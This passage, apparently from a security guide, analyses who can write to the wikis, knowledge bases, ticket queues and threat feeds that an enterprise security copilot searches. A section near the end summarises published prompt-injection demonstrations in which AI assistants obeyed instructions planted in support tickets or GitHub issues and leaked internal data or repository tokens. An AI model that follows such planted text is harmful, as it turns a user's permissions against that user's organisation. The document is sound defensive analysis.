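Stored permissions can become outdated. For Azure Data Lake Storage, Microsoft says the indexer automatically records permissions only on its first full run and when it finds new documents. If someone later changes who may read an existing file, the index keeps the old permissions until an administrator has the indexer read them again.

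Since a preview version of May 2026, the SharePoint indexer has detected changes to the permissions of a file that has its own permission list. It still misses permission changes on a folder, library or site from which files inherit their permissions. Suppose a team leader restricts access to a folder of unfinished procedures that had been open to the whole SOC by mistake. SharePoint blocks the other analysts immediately, but their copilot can go on using the drafts until someone refreshes the permissions. Until then, everyone who can write in the folder also stays in those analysts' S(u).

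Revoking someone's edit permission does not require refreshing the index, because the index never recorded that permission. Revoking it also does not remove what the person wrote. If Ana leaves the team, she may no longer be able to change the page on failed sign-ins, but the copilot will keep using her last version until someone corrects it.

The stored lists can also leave out people who have access. The SharePoint indexer does not support guest accounts or links that work for anyone or for the whole organisation, and such links can allow editing. A supplier's employee with a guest account might therefore be able to edit a procedure without appearing among its readers in the index, so the number of stored readers may not be an upper limit on the number of writers. Azure AI Search also supports only up to 32 entries per file from Data Lake Storage and 1,000 from SharePoint, and Microsoft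 warns that the service may not enforce permissions beyond these limits.

For organisations that need SharePoint's full permission model, Microsoft recommends querying SharePoint directly instead of storing copies of its permission lists. Stored copies can go out of date, and collecting them requires giving an indexing program broad rights over the organisation's sites. With a direct query, SharePoint checks whether the analyst may read a document when the analyst asks the question, but it still does not check who wrote the document.

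A connector can also apply the source's access rules incorrectly. Atlassian's *Copilot Connector Exposes Content from Pages with Inherited (Not Explicit) Restrictions*, a fault report by a member of its support staff, describes this problem in the connector between Confluence and Microsoft 365 Copilot. In Confluence, a restriction on a page also applies to the pages below it. The connector enforces restrictions set on a page itself and the permissions of the whole space, but ignores inherited restrictions.

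The fault appears when an administrator restricts a parent page to one group and creates pages below it without separate restrictions. A user outside the group can then ask Copilot about the child pages and get an answer drawn from them. The only workaround in the report is to restrict every child page individually, by hand or with a script, which Atlassian calls cumbersome and hard to maintain. In August 2026 the report had 23 votes, and nobody was assigned to fix the fault.

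Atlassian treats the fault as a leak of confidential information, but the fault also adds people to S(u), because text from anyone who can write to the exposed child pages can now reach users outside the group through Copilot. This could cause harm even without an attacker. A security team might keep draft procedures or invented training incidents under a restricted page because nobody should act on them, and a copilot using this connector could present them to an analyst as the organisation's own advice.

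## Who can edit wikis, shared drives and knowledge bases

The index records who can read a document but not who can edit it, so anyone checking edit rights has to look in the source. SharePoint, Confluence, ServiceNow and Google Drive grant those rights in quite different ways. In all four, a team that wants three editors can end up with hundreds or thousands, for instance because someone accepted a default setting or gave edit rights to a group without noticing how large it was.

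### SharePoint sites that everyone can edit

On a new SharePoint team site, everyone in the Members group can edit. Many team sites also belong to a Microsoft 365 group, a membership list that Teams, Outlook and SharePoint share. These groups are either public or private.

By default, colleagues outside the team can edit a public group's SharePoint site as well as view it. This is because SharePoint adds a special group named "Everyone except external users" to the site's Members group, as Microsoft explains in a support article. Every user whom the organisation adds to its directory automatically joins this special group. According to Microsoft, it does not appear in the Microsoft 365 admin center.

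Suppose the SOC moves its page on failed sign-ins to a SharePoint site whose Microsoft 365 group has three members, Ana, Ben and Chloe. The SOC then makes the group public so that all staff can follow the procedure. This raises the number of people who can edit the page directly from three to two thousand. The Microsoft 365 group still lists only three members, because SharePoint adds the special group "Everyone except external users" only to the site.

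Changing the permission of "Everyone except external users" from Edit to Read may not be a lasting fix. Microsoft says administrators can't change this group's default permissions on sites that belong to a Microsoft 365 group. Customers who tried it in 2019 reported on Microsoft's forum that SharePoint accepted the change but later went back to Edit. According to one of them, Martin-Coupal (2019), Microsoft's support staff said this behaviour was known and intended for public group sites. They suggested removing the site's Members group, or renaming it before changing the permission.

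Elizabeth Robinson, another customer, replied to Martin-Coupal (2019), in *"Everyone except external users" switch from Visitors to Members on PUBLIC O365 Group sites*, that the permissions on her Yammer group sites went back to the default whenever someone joined the group. Yammer is Microsoft's social network for workplaces. These reports are seven years old, but they fit what Microsoft's documentation says. An administrator who changes the permission level to Read should check it again after a few days and after a new member joins.

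Making the group private is more dependable, because the conversion removes "Everyone except external users" from Members. The SOC can then add them back by hand as readers. But the conversion clears only the default Members group, so Microsoft advises organisations that want to keep the old access to create a separate SharePoint group with the same rights and put "Everyone except external users" in it. If someone has done this, all staff can still edit the site even though its group is private.

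### Sharing links in SharePoint and OneDrive

People can also get the right to edit a single file by receiving a link, without joining any group. Microsoft describes three main types:

- An "Anyone" link works for whoever has it, inside or outside the organisation. The person doesn't sign in, and the organisation can't audit the access.
- A "People in your organization" link works for any member of the organisation who has it. Guests cannot use it.
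- A "Specific people" link works only for the people the sender names, even if one of them forwards it.

Each link also sets a permission, such as viewing or editing. When an "Anyone" link allows editing, nobody can list everyone who can edit the document directly, because any recipient can forward the link. Microsoft says "Anyone" is the default external sharing level for the whole organisation, though administrators can limit these links to viewing.

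SharePoint's default permission for sharing links matters because, as Microsoft acknowledges, users typically don't change the settings before they share. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), which publishes recommended settings for common software, lists the default as Edit in version 6.0.1 of its Microsoft 365 benchmark and advises organisations to change it to View. Maester's *Ensure the SharePoint default sharing link permission is set*, an automated test of the recommendation, repeats CIS's reasoning that users should have to choose Edit deliberately. Under the Edit default, an analyst who only wants a colleague to look at a procedure can easily give that colleague the right to rewrite it.

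Microsoft's guide to the sharing settings lists the default link types but does not mention a default permission. The University of Illinois' *Microsoft 365 Sharing Links* supports the CIS value. It reports that links on the Urbana campus defaulted to "Can edit" for everyone there until the university changed the default to "Can view" for people the sender chooses. Microsoft says individual sites can have their own default, so an administrator who changes the organisation's setting to View should check for sites that don't follow it.

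Microsoft is replacing this system with one main link for every file and folder, which Microsoft (2026) calls the hero link. The change is due to reach customers between early October and the end of November 2026. By default, the link grants permission to view and works only for people already added to the file. Users can still widen the audience to the whole organisation and change the permission to Edit.

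Existing links will continue to work, including those that allow editing. The setting that CIS recommends will apply only to these older links. Administrators can choose the hero link's default audience for each site, but not yet for the whole organisation. A view-only hero link does not remove anyone's edit rights, because SharePoint gives each person the most permissive combination of rights from links, groups, folders and the file itself.

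People who can edit a file can usually also share it. Microsoft's *Sharing files, folders, and list items* states that "Can edit" lets people share the item with others, and that people who can edit a folder can share anything in it that they can access. If Ana lets four colleagues edit a procedure and each of them lets four more people edit it, 21 people can edit it, including Ana, who chose only four of them. Microsoft says the hero link will let users control who can add people or change access to a file.

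Word documents have a further permission, "Can review", which is supposed to allow only comments and suggestions. But Microsoft warns that reviewers may be able to make untracked edits with a modified client program, and recommends checking the version history. Reviewers may therefore belong in W*(d), the set of effective writers, even though SharePoint does not list them as editors.

An organisation-wide link makes a file available to a colleague's Microsoft 365 Copilot only after that colleague activates the link, normally by clicking it. However, when someone sends the link by Outlook email or Teams chat, Microsoft activates it automatically for up to 100 individual recipients. Hugo could therefore make a false procedure available to an entire SOC's copilots with one email. If he has an edit link to a page the analysts can already read, he does not need to send them anything, because their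 copilots will retrieve his changes from that page.

Administrators can also make organisation-wide links expire, an option Microsoft scheduled for release between March and June 2026 (*Set expiration policies for "People in your organization" sharing links*). The option is off by default, so an old edit link can keep working long after its project has ended.

### Confluence spaces and roles

Confluence organises pages into spaces, and people mostly get their edit rights for a whole space at once. Atlassian is replacing its long list of individual permissions with roles. Atlassian's *What are Confluence's roles?* lists four default ones:

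- Viewers can read and comment.
- Collaborators can also add and edit content.
- Managers can also manage people.
- Admins manage everything in the space.

Collaborators, Managers and Admins can write directly to the space's pages. If the copilot's connector copies comments into the index, Viewers can also write to the index by commenting.

A Confluence administrator can set which groups get which role in new spaces. Atlassian's *Set default access for all new spaces created* calls this a recommended starting point and "not a hard limit". In effect, whoever runs a space can later add all Confluence users or raise them from Viewer to Collaborator. Atlassian's guides explain how to change the default but do not name the role ordinary users have on a brand-new site. An administrator can find it under "Defaults for new spaces" in the space permissions. Thiago P (2024), of Atlassian's support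 staff, directed a customer to the equivalent menu in the older system to find out which groups new spaces included.

Every user of a Confluence site can edit a space if either a default access group or the user class "All Confluence users" has the Collaborator role there. People join the default group, often named confluence-users, when they get access to Confluence. The user class always includes everyone who can use the site. Atlassian's *Manage access to your Confluence site* also shows how an administrator can give a group or class a role in all spaces in one step.

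Adding a lower role does not limit anyone, because Confluence permissions are additive:

rights of u in a space = the union of the rights that u gets from every source.

Atlassian's *What are user classes?* gives the example of a space where all users are Collaborators, so people an administrator separately lists as Viewers can still edit. For the same reason, removing someone from the SOC-Editors group doesn't stop them from editing if they also have the Collaborator role through the class of all users. Confluence shows each source of access in the space's Users table, so an administrator can check them before removing one.

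Restricting a page can limit editing to a few people. In a space that two thousand people may edit, the SOC could allow only Ana, Ben and Chloe to change the page on failed sign-ins. But people with permission to manage access to content can lift the restriction. On sites still moving to roles, so can people who may manage all content in the space. The restriction also doesn't stop other Collaborators from creating a second page with nearly the same title, which the copilot's search could return instead of the original.

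Confluence used to treat creating and editing content as a single permission and now separates them. A custom role could presumably let people add new pages without changing existing ones. But Atlassian gives both new permissions to everyone who had the old one, so the same people can edit until an administrator changes their permissions.

Confluence's move to role-based access can change who may edit a space. Atlassian's *FAQ* on the change explains that existing sites at first keep their old combinations of permissions, which Confluence labels "Custom access". When a site's transition period ends, people and groups who still have Custom access get a fallback role chosen by an administrator. If that role is Collaborator, a group that could only read a space will gain the right to edit it, while if it is Viewer, some maintainers will lose their edit rights.

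Guests and anonymous visitors need a separate check. Confluence sometimes assigns guests a role automatically, and administrators can change that role where Atlassian has made it configurable. Anonymous visitors, who usually include anyone on the internet, start with "View only" access when someone opens a space to them. Unlike the Viewer role, this access doesn't let them comment. A space administrator can raise them to Viewer or to Collaborator, which lets them write in the space without an account.

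Confluence doesn't let anyone assign a role with permissions they don't hold themselves. This would stop a Collaborator from becoming an Admin through the space's settings, but someone who controls the membership of a group that already has the Admin role could still add themselves to that group.

### ServiceNow knowledge bases

Many organisations keep their procedures in ServiceNow alongside their tickets, as articles in knowledge bases. Access depends on conditions called user criteria. "Can Read" criteria determine who may view articles, and "Can Contribute" criteria determine who may create, change and retire them.

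If a knowledge base has no criteria, all users can read it and any user with a role can contribute to it, according to ServiceNow's *Managing access to knowledge bases and knowledge articles*. A role in ServiceNow is a set of permissions for a certain kind of work. Employees who only submit requests often have no role, but help-desk staff, approvers and people who run reports commonly do. If 300 of the company's two thousand employees have a role, all 300 could write directly to a knowledge base that the SOC set up for three authors but left without criteria.

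ServiceNow checks contribute access separately from read access. If "Can Contribute" is empty and the system property glide.knowman.block_access_with_no_user_criteria is false, everyone with at least one role can contribute. Contributors can normally also read every article in the knowledge base. A manager who enters the SOC under "Can Read" but leaves "Can Contribute" empty may therefore have given everyone else with a role both read and write access.

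If the property is true, only people with special privileges can contribute to an unprotected knowledge base. ServiceNow's *Restrict knowledge bases access* recommends setting it to true and rates the severity of the risk otherwise at 9.1, or critical. But the property has no default value, and ServiceNow treats a missing value as false. The same page says all users can write to unprotected knowledge bases, while the access guide, which describes the checks in more detail, says only users with a role can.

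In January 2024 ServiceNow warned customers who had a knowledge base property missing or set to false that people might be able to read their articles without signing in. Jcarloss posted the notice in *Potential Misconfiguration of Knowledge Base User Criteria* to ask whether other customers had received it. The same property also determines who may edit.

The defaults are somewhat stricter on systems with the Explicit Roles plugin, which other ServiceNow products can install. The plugin gives internal users a role named snc_internal. By default, everyone with this role can read new knowledge bases, and those who also have at least one other role can contribute. This prevents outside customers from editing, but the 300 employees in the example could still edit. Knowledge bases that existed before the plugin don't get these defaults unless an administrator runs a repair script.

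ServiceNow administrators can exclude people from a broad grant, which Confluence's additive permissions do not allow. ServiceNow denies contribute access to anyone who meets both the "Can Contribute" and "Cannot Contribute" criteria, so the SOC could let a large department contribute but exclude its contractors.

A knowledge base's owner and managers can contribute regardless of its contribute criteria, and can change those criteria. Knowledge administrators can do the same in all knowledge bases except scoped ones, which belong to a particular application. An article can also have an ownership group, whose members can change that article even if they do not meet the criteria. The SOC cannot set contribute criteria for a single article, so it cannot use them to protect one important procedure from the knowledge base's other contributors.

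Approval can prevent a contributor's text from reaching readers immediately. ServiceNow's *Knowledge workflows* describes two standard ways to publish:

- With Approval Publish, the article goes to a manager of the knowledge base for review. If the manager rejects it, it remains a draft. Where ownership groups are in use, their members receive the request.
- With Instant Publish, the article appears without anyone's approval.

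Each knowledge base can thus require approval or not. ServiceNow's *Knowledge flows*, which covers the newer version of this feature, says whoever sets up a knowledge base has to choose a publishing flow, either one of these or a custom one. An organisation has to check this field in each knowledge base the copilot searches.

Where approval applies, a contributor can place false text in a published article only if an approver accepts it. This is an obstacle, but how much it helps depends on how carefully the approver reads. An approver who looks only for false statements could pass accurate but misleading documents like those Fan and colleagues tested. Approval also protects the copilot only if the index leaves out drafts. People who can edit the script that selects approvers can change who does the checking, so they may belong in W*(d) too.

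### Google Drive

In Google Drive, individuals own the files in My Drive and the organisation owns the files in shared drives. A new file in My Drive is private unless an administrator has changed the default, according to Google's *Set general access sharing options for your organization*. Its owner can share it with named people or with a wider audience, which is the entire organisation by default.

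Each member of a shared drive has one of five access levels, which Google's *How file access works in shared drives* lists as Manager, Content manager, Contributor, Commenter and Viewer. Managers, Content managers and Contributors can create and edit files and share individual files with non-members. Managers and, by default, Content managers can also share whole folders.

Patronum, which sells software for managing Google Workspace, says new members of a shared drive become Content managers by default. Google's guide to access levels does not list a default, so an organisation should check which level its users see when they add someone. If Patronum is right, a Manager who adds a group and accepts the suggested level lets every member of the group edit and share all ordinary folders.

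A shared drive can have up to 100 groups and 50,000 individual people as members, according to Google's *Manage shared drives as an admin*. A member's access level on the drive is the minimum for the folders inside it, so the SOC cannot give all staff edit rights on the drive and then make them Viewers in the procedures folder. A Manager can exclude people from a folder by making it limited-access. If everyone should be able to read the procedures, it is better to make all staff Viewers of the drive and give only the SOC edit rights on the folder, which Google suggests for similar cases.

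Editors can share files with people the Managers do not know about. When someone requests access to a file, Google sends the request to the file's creator, and to the Managers only if the creator lacks permission to share it. Ben could give a supplier's employee access to a procedure he created without asking Ana, who manages the drive. If the organisation allows it, he could also share the file with someone who has no Google account.

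Moving files can also add editors. If Ana moves a folder from her My Drive into the SOC's shared drive, people who could already edit the folder become Content managers of it. Permissions set directly on a file stay with the file. If a team moves a folder of old procedures this way, the people who could edit it may also get access to whatever the team adds to it later.

Administrators can prevent much of this by blocking outsiders, stopping members from sharing files with non-members, or reserving folder sharing for Managers. On the Business Starter plan, all these kinds of sharing remain allowed. On other plans, an administrator can set the defaults for new shared drives, but existing drives keep their settings. Google (2023) suggested that organisations with many old drives use a script to change the settings. The University of Indianapolis tightened all three defaults, but only for drives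 created from 24 July 2024 (UIndy, *Modify your shared drive access levels*).

When someone tightens the sharing settings of an existing shared drive, outside editors lose access to files already shared with them, but Google keeps their permissions on those files. If a Manager allows external sharing again a year later, perhaps for an unrelated project, the same outsiders can edit the files again.

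### Whether a new setting changes old content

A secure current setting can be misleading because older permissions may remain in place. In June 2024 the University of Cambridge (2024) announced that, from 2 July, people setting permissions on its SharePoint sites would no longer be able to choose "Everyone" or "Everyone except external users". The university's Microsoft 365 directory included external guests, who would not normally count as members. The university did not apply the change to existing sites, so those with these permissions remained open to the same groups.

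After that date, a site from June 2024 could still be open to these groups. An administrator might conclude that no site was, because the option to open a new site to them was missing. The announcement does not separate sites where the groups could edit from those where they could only read, so the number of extra writers is unknown. For a copilot, the older sites may well matter more, because an organisation's response procedures and records of past incidents build up over years.

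Microsoft changed existing permissions in OneDrive, where staff keep their personal work files. *We will remove the EEEU sharing permission from root web* (Microsoft, 2025) scheduled the removal of "Everyone except external users" from the top level and default document library of these accounts between April and September 2025. This did not resolve broad access on SharePoint sites. In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a report that lists individual files open to "Everyone" or "Everyone except external users". Administrators could previously identify only the sites. The report finds old permissions but does not remove them.

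The table lists who can write under the usual defaults and whether changing the setting affects what is already there.

| System | Default writers | Setting that changes this | Does it affect existing content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SharePoint site of a public group | All staff except external users | Make the group private | Yes, but other groups that contain all staff keep their rights |
| Older SharePoint and OneDrive links | People who can use the link, if the sender keeps the Edit default | Set the default link permission to View | No, old links keep their permission |
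| New hero links | Nobody beyond the people who can already edit | The sender can widen the audience and allow editing | Yes, for that file or folder, while older links still work |
| Confluence | People whose default role in new spaces is Collaborator or higher | Defaults for new spaces | No, administrators have to change existing spaces separately |
| ServiceNow knowledge base without criteria | All users with a role | Set the blocking property to true, or add "Can Contribute" criteria | Yes |
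| ServiceNow knowledge base created with Explicit Roles | Internal users with at least one other role | Narrow the "Can Contribute" criteria | Yes, but knowledge bases older than the plugin need the repair script to get these defaults |
| Google My Drive | The file's owner | General access default for new items | No, it applies to new items |
| Google shared drive | Contributors, Content managers and Managers | Members' access levels, and the sharing settings for non-members | Yes when someone changes the drive itself, no when an administrator changes only the defaults |

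## How outsiders write through tickets, mail and threat feeds

An outsider who cannot edit a company's restricted wiki pages can still send it an email. Organisations want outsiders to report faults and suspicious messages, so they provide support addresses, customer portals, web forms and mailboxes for reported phishing (fraudulent messages that try to steal passwords or money). If the copilot searches the resulting tickets and other records, an outsider's text can end up in the answer it gives an analyst.

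### One email on its way into the index

Suppose Victor, who has no connection with the company, emails its support address. He falsely claims that the company's payroll supplier has moved to new servers and that failed sign-ins from them are a known fault. The company keeps its tickets in ServiceNow and has left the mail settings at their defaults.

1. The company's mail server receives the message. It may check whether Victor's domain, the part of his address after the @ sign, authorises the server that sent it. Victor uses his own domain, so he passes.
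2. ServiceNow compares his address with its user records. According to ServiceNow's *User impersonations and inbound actions*, the system acts as the matching user if there is one, and otherwise as a built-in user named Guest. Victor becomes Guest.
3. ServiceNow looks for a watermark, a code in its own emails that lets it match replies to tickets. Victor's message has none. By default, the system then tries to create an incident, its usual kind of ticket, as ServiceNow's *Inbound email actions* explains.
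4. The body of the email goes into the ticket's Additional Comments field, according to ServiceNow's *Inbound email action examples*. Any attachments go into the ticket as well.
5. A connector copies the ticket into the index, along with the list of people who may read it.
6. Weeks later, Farid asks the copilot about failed sign-ins from the payroll supplier, and it retrieves Victor's ticket.

ServiceNow checks the sender's identity in step 2, but if it doesn't recognise Victor, only the name on the ticket changes. Farid can see that the caller was Guest only if the connector copies the caller field and the copilot displays it. ServiceNow's *Create an inbound email action* describes an option that lets an administrator require senders to have certain roles before their mail triggers an action.

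ServiceNow identifies a sender by the "From" address, so if someone forges Ana's address and the mail server lets the message through, ServiceNow will treat the message as hers. The check in step 1 helps against people who pretend to be colleagues, but not against a stranger who uses his own address.

### Unknown senders in ServiceNow

By default, ServiceNow accepts incoming mail but does not create user records for unknown senders, according to ServiceNow's *Inbound email configuration*. An administrator can turn on automatic user creation and limit it to trusted domains. However, ServiceNow's *Enable automatic user creation* warns that the system may still process messages from other domains, and recommends an address filter to ignore them. Locking the Guest account also prevents unknown senders from triggering actions.

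ServiceNow's *Restrict emails by domain for user creation (instance security hardening)* contradicts this warning, stating that the system ignores mail from domains outside the trusted list unless the address belongs to an existing user. An administrator can check which is correct by sending a test message from a private address and looking for a new ticket. Marking a domain as untrusted on the security dashboard does not block its mail, because ServiceNow uses that label only for tracking.

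Automatic user creation gives every new account the same default password, which makes it easier for someone else to break into the accounts, as ServiceNow's *Disable creating users from incoming emails [Updated in Securty Center 1.3]* acknowledges. Users have to change the password when they first sign in, but a person who has only sent one email may never sign in and change it.

Outsiders may also try to add text to an existing ticket. ServiceNow's *Inbound email action processing* explains that a reply without a watermark can still match a ticket if its subject line has a prefix such as "RE:" and the ticket number. Watermarks now contain a random string, but a ticket number like INC0005574 looks fairly easy to guess. ServiceNow says that people still need write access to any record they update by mail, so Guest may be unable to change the ticket. Someone who forges an analyst's address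 might be able to, since the system would act as that analyst.

### Sign-up and comments in Jira Service Management

In Jira Service Management, Atlassian's ticket system, an administrator decides for the whole site whether customers can create their own accounts. Each team decides who can send requests to its service space. According to an older Atlassian guide to the cloud version, only customers the team has added can send requests by default, so Victor's email would not become a ticket.

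Atlassian's *Configure access settings for your customers* describes how the site-wide choices affect unknown people:

- If customers cannot create accounts, Jira disables the sign-up links and does not process mail from unknown senders.
- If they can, a person can sign up through the help centre or simply send an email.
- If the administrator also allows requests without a login, anyone can use the portal by typing in an email address. Jira creates an account for that address, and the person has to set a password and log in only to view the request later.

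With the last option, a ticket apparently exists before the sender has shown that the address is theirs. Atlassian's *Enable automatic accounts creation through email requests*, updated in July 2026, explains how a team can accept email from new senders without a verification message if it sets its space to "Open". The site-wide settings apply to every space, so if an administrator allows sign-up for the sales department's customers, strangers can also write to a SOC space that someone once set to "Open".

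Atlassian's *Managing access to your service project* warns that teams have "no control over who can create an account and raise requests" if they choose the open setting in the Data Center version, which customers run on their own servers. It strongly recommends requiring a Jira account instead. A trap for spambots makes automatic sign-up harder but does not stop a person from filling in the form.

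Administrators can restrict an open Jira site to particular email domains. Jira then ignores mail from external customers at other domains, as Atlassian's *Set up and manage help center access* explains. If a company allows the domain of a supplier with 10,000 employees, it admits all of them, including those who have never worked with the company.

Customers can comment on their own requests and share them with others, according to Atlassian's *How to Manage Access to Jira Service Management Projects and Requests*. If the site and the space allow it, a customer can also create accounts for other people by putting their addresses in the "To" or "CC" field of an email, as described in Atlassian's *Create new accounts through email*.

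By default, Jira does not let someone who isn't a participant in a request comment on it by email. If they include the ticket's key in an email, Jira opens a new ticket instead. Atlassian's *Allow external emails to be added as comments on issues* shows how an administrator can accept these emails as comments on the original ticket. Jira labels them "NOT A REQUEST PARTICIPANT", which warns anyone reading the ticket in Jira. A copilot would also need this label, which would be lost if the index stored only the comment's text.

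### Mailboxes for phishing and machine reports

A mailbox for reported phishing is meant to collect text from attackers, unlike a support queue, where most messages are honest. ServiceNow's *Create security incidents from User Reported Phishing emails* describes how an employee's report becomes a security incident. ServiceNow first applies its "Deny" rules, which keep certain messages from becoming incidents. If a message then matches an "Allow" rule, the system stores its body in a phishing record and creates an incident from that record. The last step is off until an administrator copies and activates the flow for it.

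One of ServiceNow's sample rules accepts all mail sent or forwarded to a security address. If that address accepts mail from outside, Victor can write to it himself and does not need an employee to report his message.

Victor might still prefer to email many employees. ServiceNow keeps a record for each report and by default adds a child incident when a message resembles an earlier one. If twenty people report the same email, the system could hold twenty records with nearly identical text. A copilot that searches the phishing records could then retrieve several copies of Victor's text, unless its search removes duplicates. Mohanty and colleagues found that several poisoned passages mislead a model more often than one does.

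Some assistants read reported emails without waiting for a question. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, part of Security Copilot, runs automatically when an employee's report creates an alert. It can read the email's content and change the alert, which it closes if it classifies the email as harmless. Otherwise, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. The agent works either under its own identity or under a user account whose permissions it inherits. Microsoft recommends giving it only the permissions it needs, but these must include permission to read text that an attacker may have written. Microsoft says the agent improved accuracy in controlled evaluations, but those results may not hold for emails written to deceive it.

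Security teams also receive email from machines, such as malware scanners and firewalls. ServiceNow's *Security Operations email parsing* states that "any system that can send an email" can create security records. ServiceNow matches each message against parsers, which extract fields such as the name of the infected computer. One email can create several incidents, and a rule for duplicates can make an email update an existing incident. An outsider who knows the address and the format of a scanner's reports might be able to imitate them, so it is safer to accept mail at this address only from the scanners.

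### Assistants that obeyed a ticket

Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) of Cato Networks, a security company, showed in *Cato CTRL Threat Research* what can happen when an assistant takes instructions from a ticket. In their demonstration, an outsider submits a ticket through a Jira Service Management portal, and a support engineer processes it with Claude Sonnet. Claude is connected to Jira through Atlassian's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking language models to other programs.

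The assistant used the engineer's permissions to follow the instructions in the ticket. It collected internal data and wrote it back into the ticket, where the outsider could read it without ever having access to the MCP server. Waizel and colleagues don't mention a fix by Atlassian, and they consider this a general pattern, not a flaw in one vendor's product. They recommend blocking or flagging the assistant's attempts to create or edit records, and Cato's own product can do this.

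Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called this a classic case of the "lethal trifecta". He uses the term for an assistant that can access private data, reads untrusted text and can send data out. A copilot that can only answer questions may have no way to send data out, but it can still give an analyst false information.

In August 2025, Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs published a similar attack that reached Cursor, a coding assistant, through a Jira support ticket (Snyk, 2025). The software developer Liran Tal explains that the attacker only had to email the support team, whose system turned the message into a ticket. A programmer then asked Cursor to work on the ticket.

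Orca Security discovered RoguePilot, a flaw that let outsiders send prompts to GitHub's assistant, Copilot, through GitHub issues. GitHub Codespaces gives programmers an online workspace with Copilot built in. When a programmer opened a workspace from an issue, Copilot automatically received the issue's description as a prompt. Anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue in a public repository.

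The instructions could be in a part of the issue that GitHub does not display, so the programmer would not see them. Copilot followed them and leaked a token, a secret key that usually lets its holder read and change the repository. The outsider could then use the rights of the programmer's workspace to take over the repository. The Hacker News reported in February 2026 that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had fixed the flaw, and SecurityWeek also reported a patch. Strangers can still open issues, so other assistants that read them need their own protection.

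All of these are demonstrations by security companies, which gave no success rates, and none involved a SOC's copilot. They show, however, that an outsider can reach an assistant through a normal intake channel while an employee is doing routine work. In these cases the employee had already chosen the ticket or issue, so the attack did not depend on a search finding it. The same is true when an analyst asks a copilot to summarise a ticket. If the analyst asks a general question, the search still has to retrieve the poisoned ticket from among everything else in the index.

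### When a closed ticket becomes an article

Support teams often turn solved tickets into knowledge articles, which can move an outsider's text from the ticket queue into a source that analysts trust more.

Suppose Ben closes Victor's ticket without contacting the payroll supplier. A month later he turns it into an article, "Failed sign-ins from the payroll supplier". The article has Ben's name on it and sits next to the SOC's reviewed procedures. It will stay in the copilot's index even if the company later removes tickets from the index, and deleting the original ticket will not correct the article.

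Victor counts as an effective writer of the article if a program copies tickets into articles automatically, as with any synced source. If Ben checks the claim and writes his own account, Victor has only given him information. If Ben pastes the text in without checking it, the decision is formally his, but Victor's words still reach the copilot.

Even where articles need approval, the approver has little reason to suspect a clearly written one from an experienced colleague. A link to the original ticket would at least show that the claim came from Guest. Under Biba's low-water-mark policy, the article would keep the low integrity level of the ticket queue until someone verified it independently.

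### Who writes threat feeds

A threat feed is a regularly updated collection of information about attacks, such as suspicious internet addresses, harmful files and descriptions of attackers' methods. Most of its writers work outside the organisation that reads it. A false entry could lead a copilot to tell an analyst that a harmless address is dangerous, or that a dangerous one belongs to a well-known company.

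Some feeds come from one company's researchers, but others accept entries from the public. On Open Threat Exchange, a free community platform, anyone who registers can publish a set of suspicious addresses and files with a description. VirusTotal, a Google service that scans files with many antivirus programs, accepts uploads even from people without an account. A commercial feed may also draw on public submissions, so a SOC needs to ask its supplier where the entries come from.

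MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat information, relays entries between organisations. An entry's author can keep it on one server, share it with connected servers or limit it to a named sharing group. If the author chooses "All communities", each server can pass the entry on to the next, so a SOC that connects to one trusted partner can receive text from organisations it has never dealt with. MISP records which organisation created an entry, but the copilot can show this to an analyst only if the connector copies it.

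Many feeds use TAXII, a standard for exchanging threat information between programs. In version 2.1, published by the standards body OASIS (2021), a server can have several areas, each of which often represents one trust group and may have its own access rules. Each area groups its entries into collections. Every collection has can_read and can_write fields, which Cisco's documentation marks as required. An example from ThreatConnect shows a collection that is readable but not writable.

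Under the TAXII standard, the can_write field shows whether the account making the request can write to a collection, but Tessl's guide to a TAXII client defines it as whether the collection allows write operations. Other organisations may still be able to add entries when the SOC's account gets "false", and only the server's operator can say which ones. If the SOC's account gets "true", anyone who steals its credentials can also write to the collection.

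By default, a TAXII server returns only the latest version of an entry, so someone who can publish a new version can replace what readers receive, although readers can still request older versions. An entry may also take effect before any analyst reads it. In a 2017 discussion of the standard on an OASIS mailing list, one participant described devices that would accept submitted threat information and immediately add it to a watch list or start a remediation.

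An incident from 2020 shows how open submission can distort a shared source. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists it as "VirusTotal Poisoning". Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, software that locks files and demands payment. Someone had used a program to produce many variants of one sample, and the variants had reached VirusTotal within a short time. Some of them did not run but were still classified as the same family. Many similar entries may therefore come from a single source, which matters if a copilot treats repetition as confirmation. The incident predates security copilots and does not show that one would repeat a false report.

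### Why a head count fails for anonymous writers

Outside writers differ in how much the organisation knows about them, and this affects what it can usefully count.

| Grade | Typical ways in | What the organisation knows | What it can count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Email to an open address, a portal without login, a file upload without an account | At most an address, which may be false | Open channels and the documents that come through them |
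| Self-registered | Sign-up on a customer portal, GitHub or a community feed | Usually a working email address | Accounts that have written something |
| Vetted member | An invited customer, a supplier or a member of a sharing group | A person or organisation that somebody approved | Approved organisations and their accounts |

If the copilot searches tickets from an open support address, its write surface includes everyone who can send an email, which is several billion people. That number is correct but useless, because it would stay the same if David were removed as the owner of SOC-Editors. He would lose the power to change the official procedure, but he could still send email. Counting the addresses that have written so far doesn't help either, because Victor can use fifty addresses and a new sender can appear tomorrow.

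Listing anonymous channels separately from named writers is more useful. For the page on failed sign-ins and the ticket queue, a company might record five people who can edit the page and one open support address. It can also measure the share of indexed documents that came through that address, which would be 7.5% if 1,500 of 20,000 were tickets from unknown senders. In ServiceNow, an administrator can find many of these tickets by searching for Guest in the Caller field, provided automatic user creation was off when they arrived.

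Where outsiders can register themselves, the number of existing accounts doesn't show how many people could write, because one person may have several accounts and new people can register at any time. The number is a better guide if the organisation closes sign-up or limits it to certain domains. The organisation can also block an account that posts false text, but its owner may open another.

Vetted members are the easiest to count, but they are organisations, and each may have several people who can publish. If a sharing group has 40 members and each has ten accounts that can publish, 400 accounts can write to the feed, and the SOC may know only a few of their users. Waizel and colleagues also describe a hypothetical attack in which an intruder, whom the company never vetted, takes over a vetted partner's email account and submits a request through the partner's portal.

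## Service accounts, connectors and apps that can write

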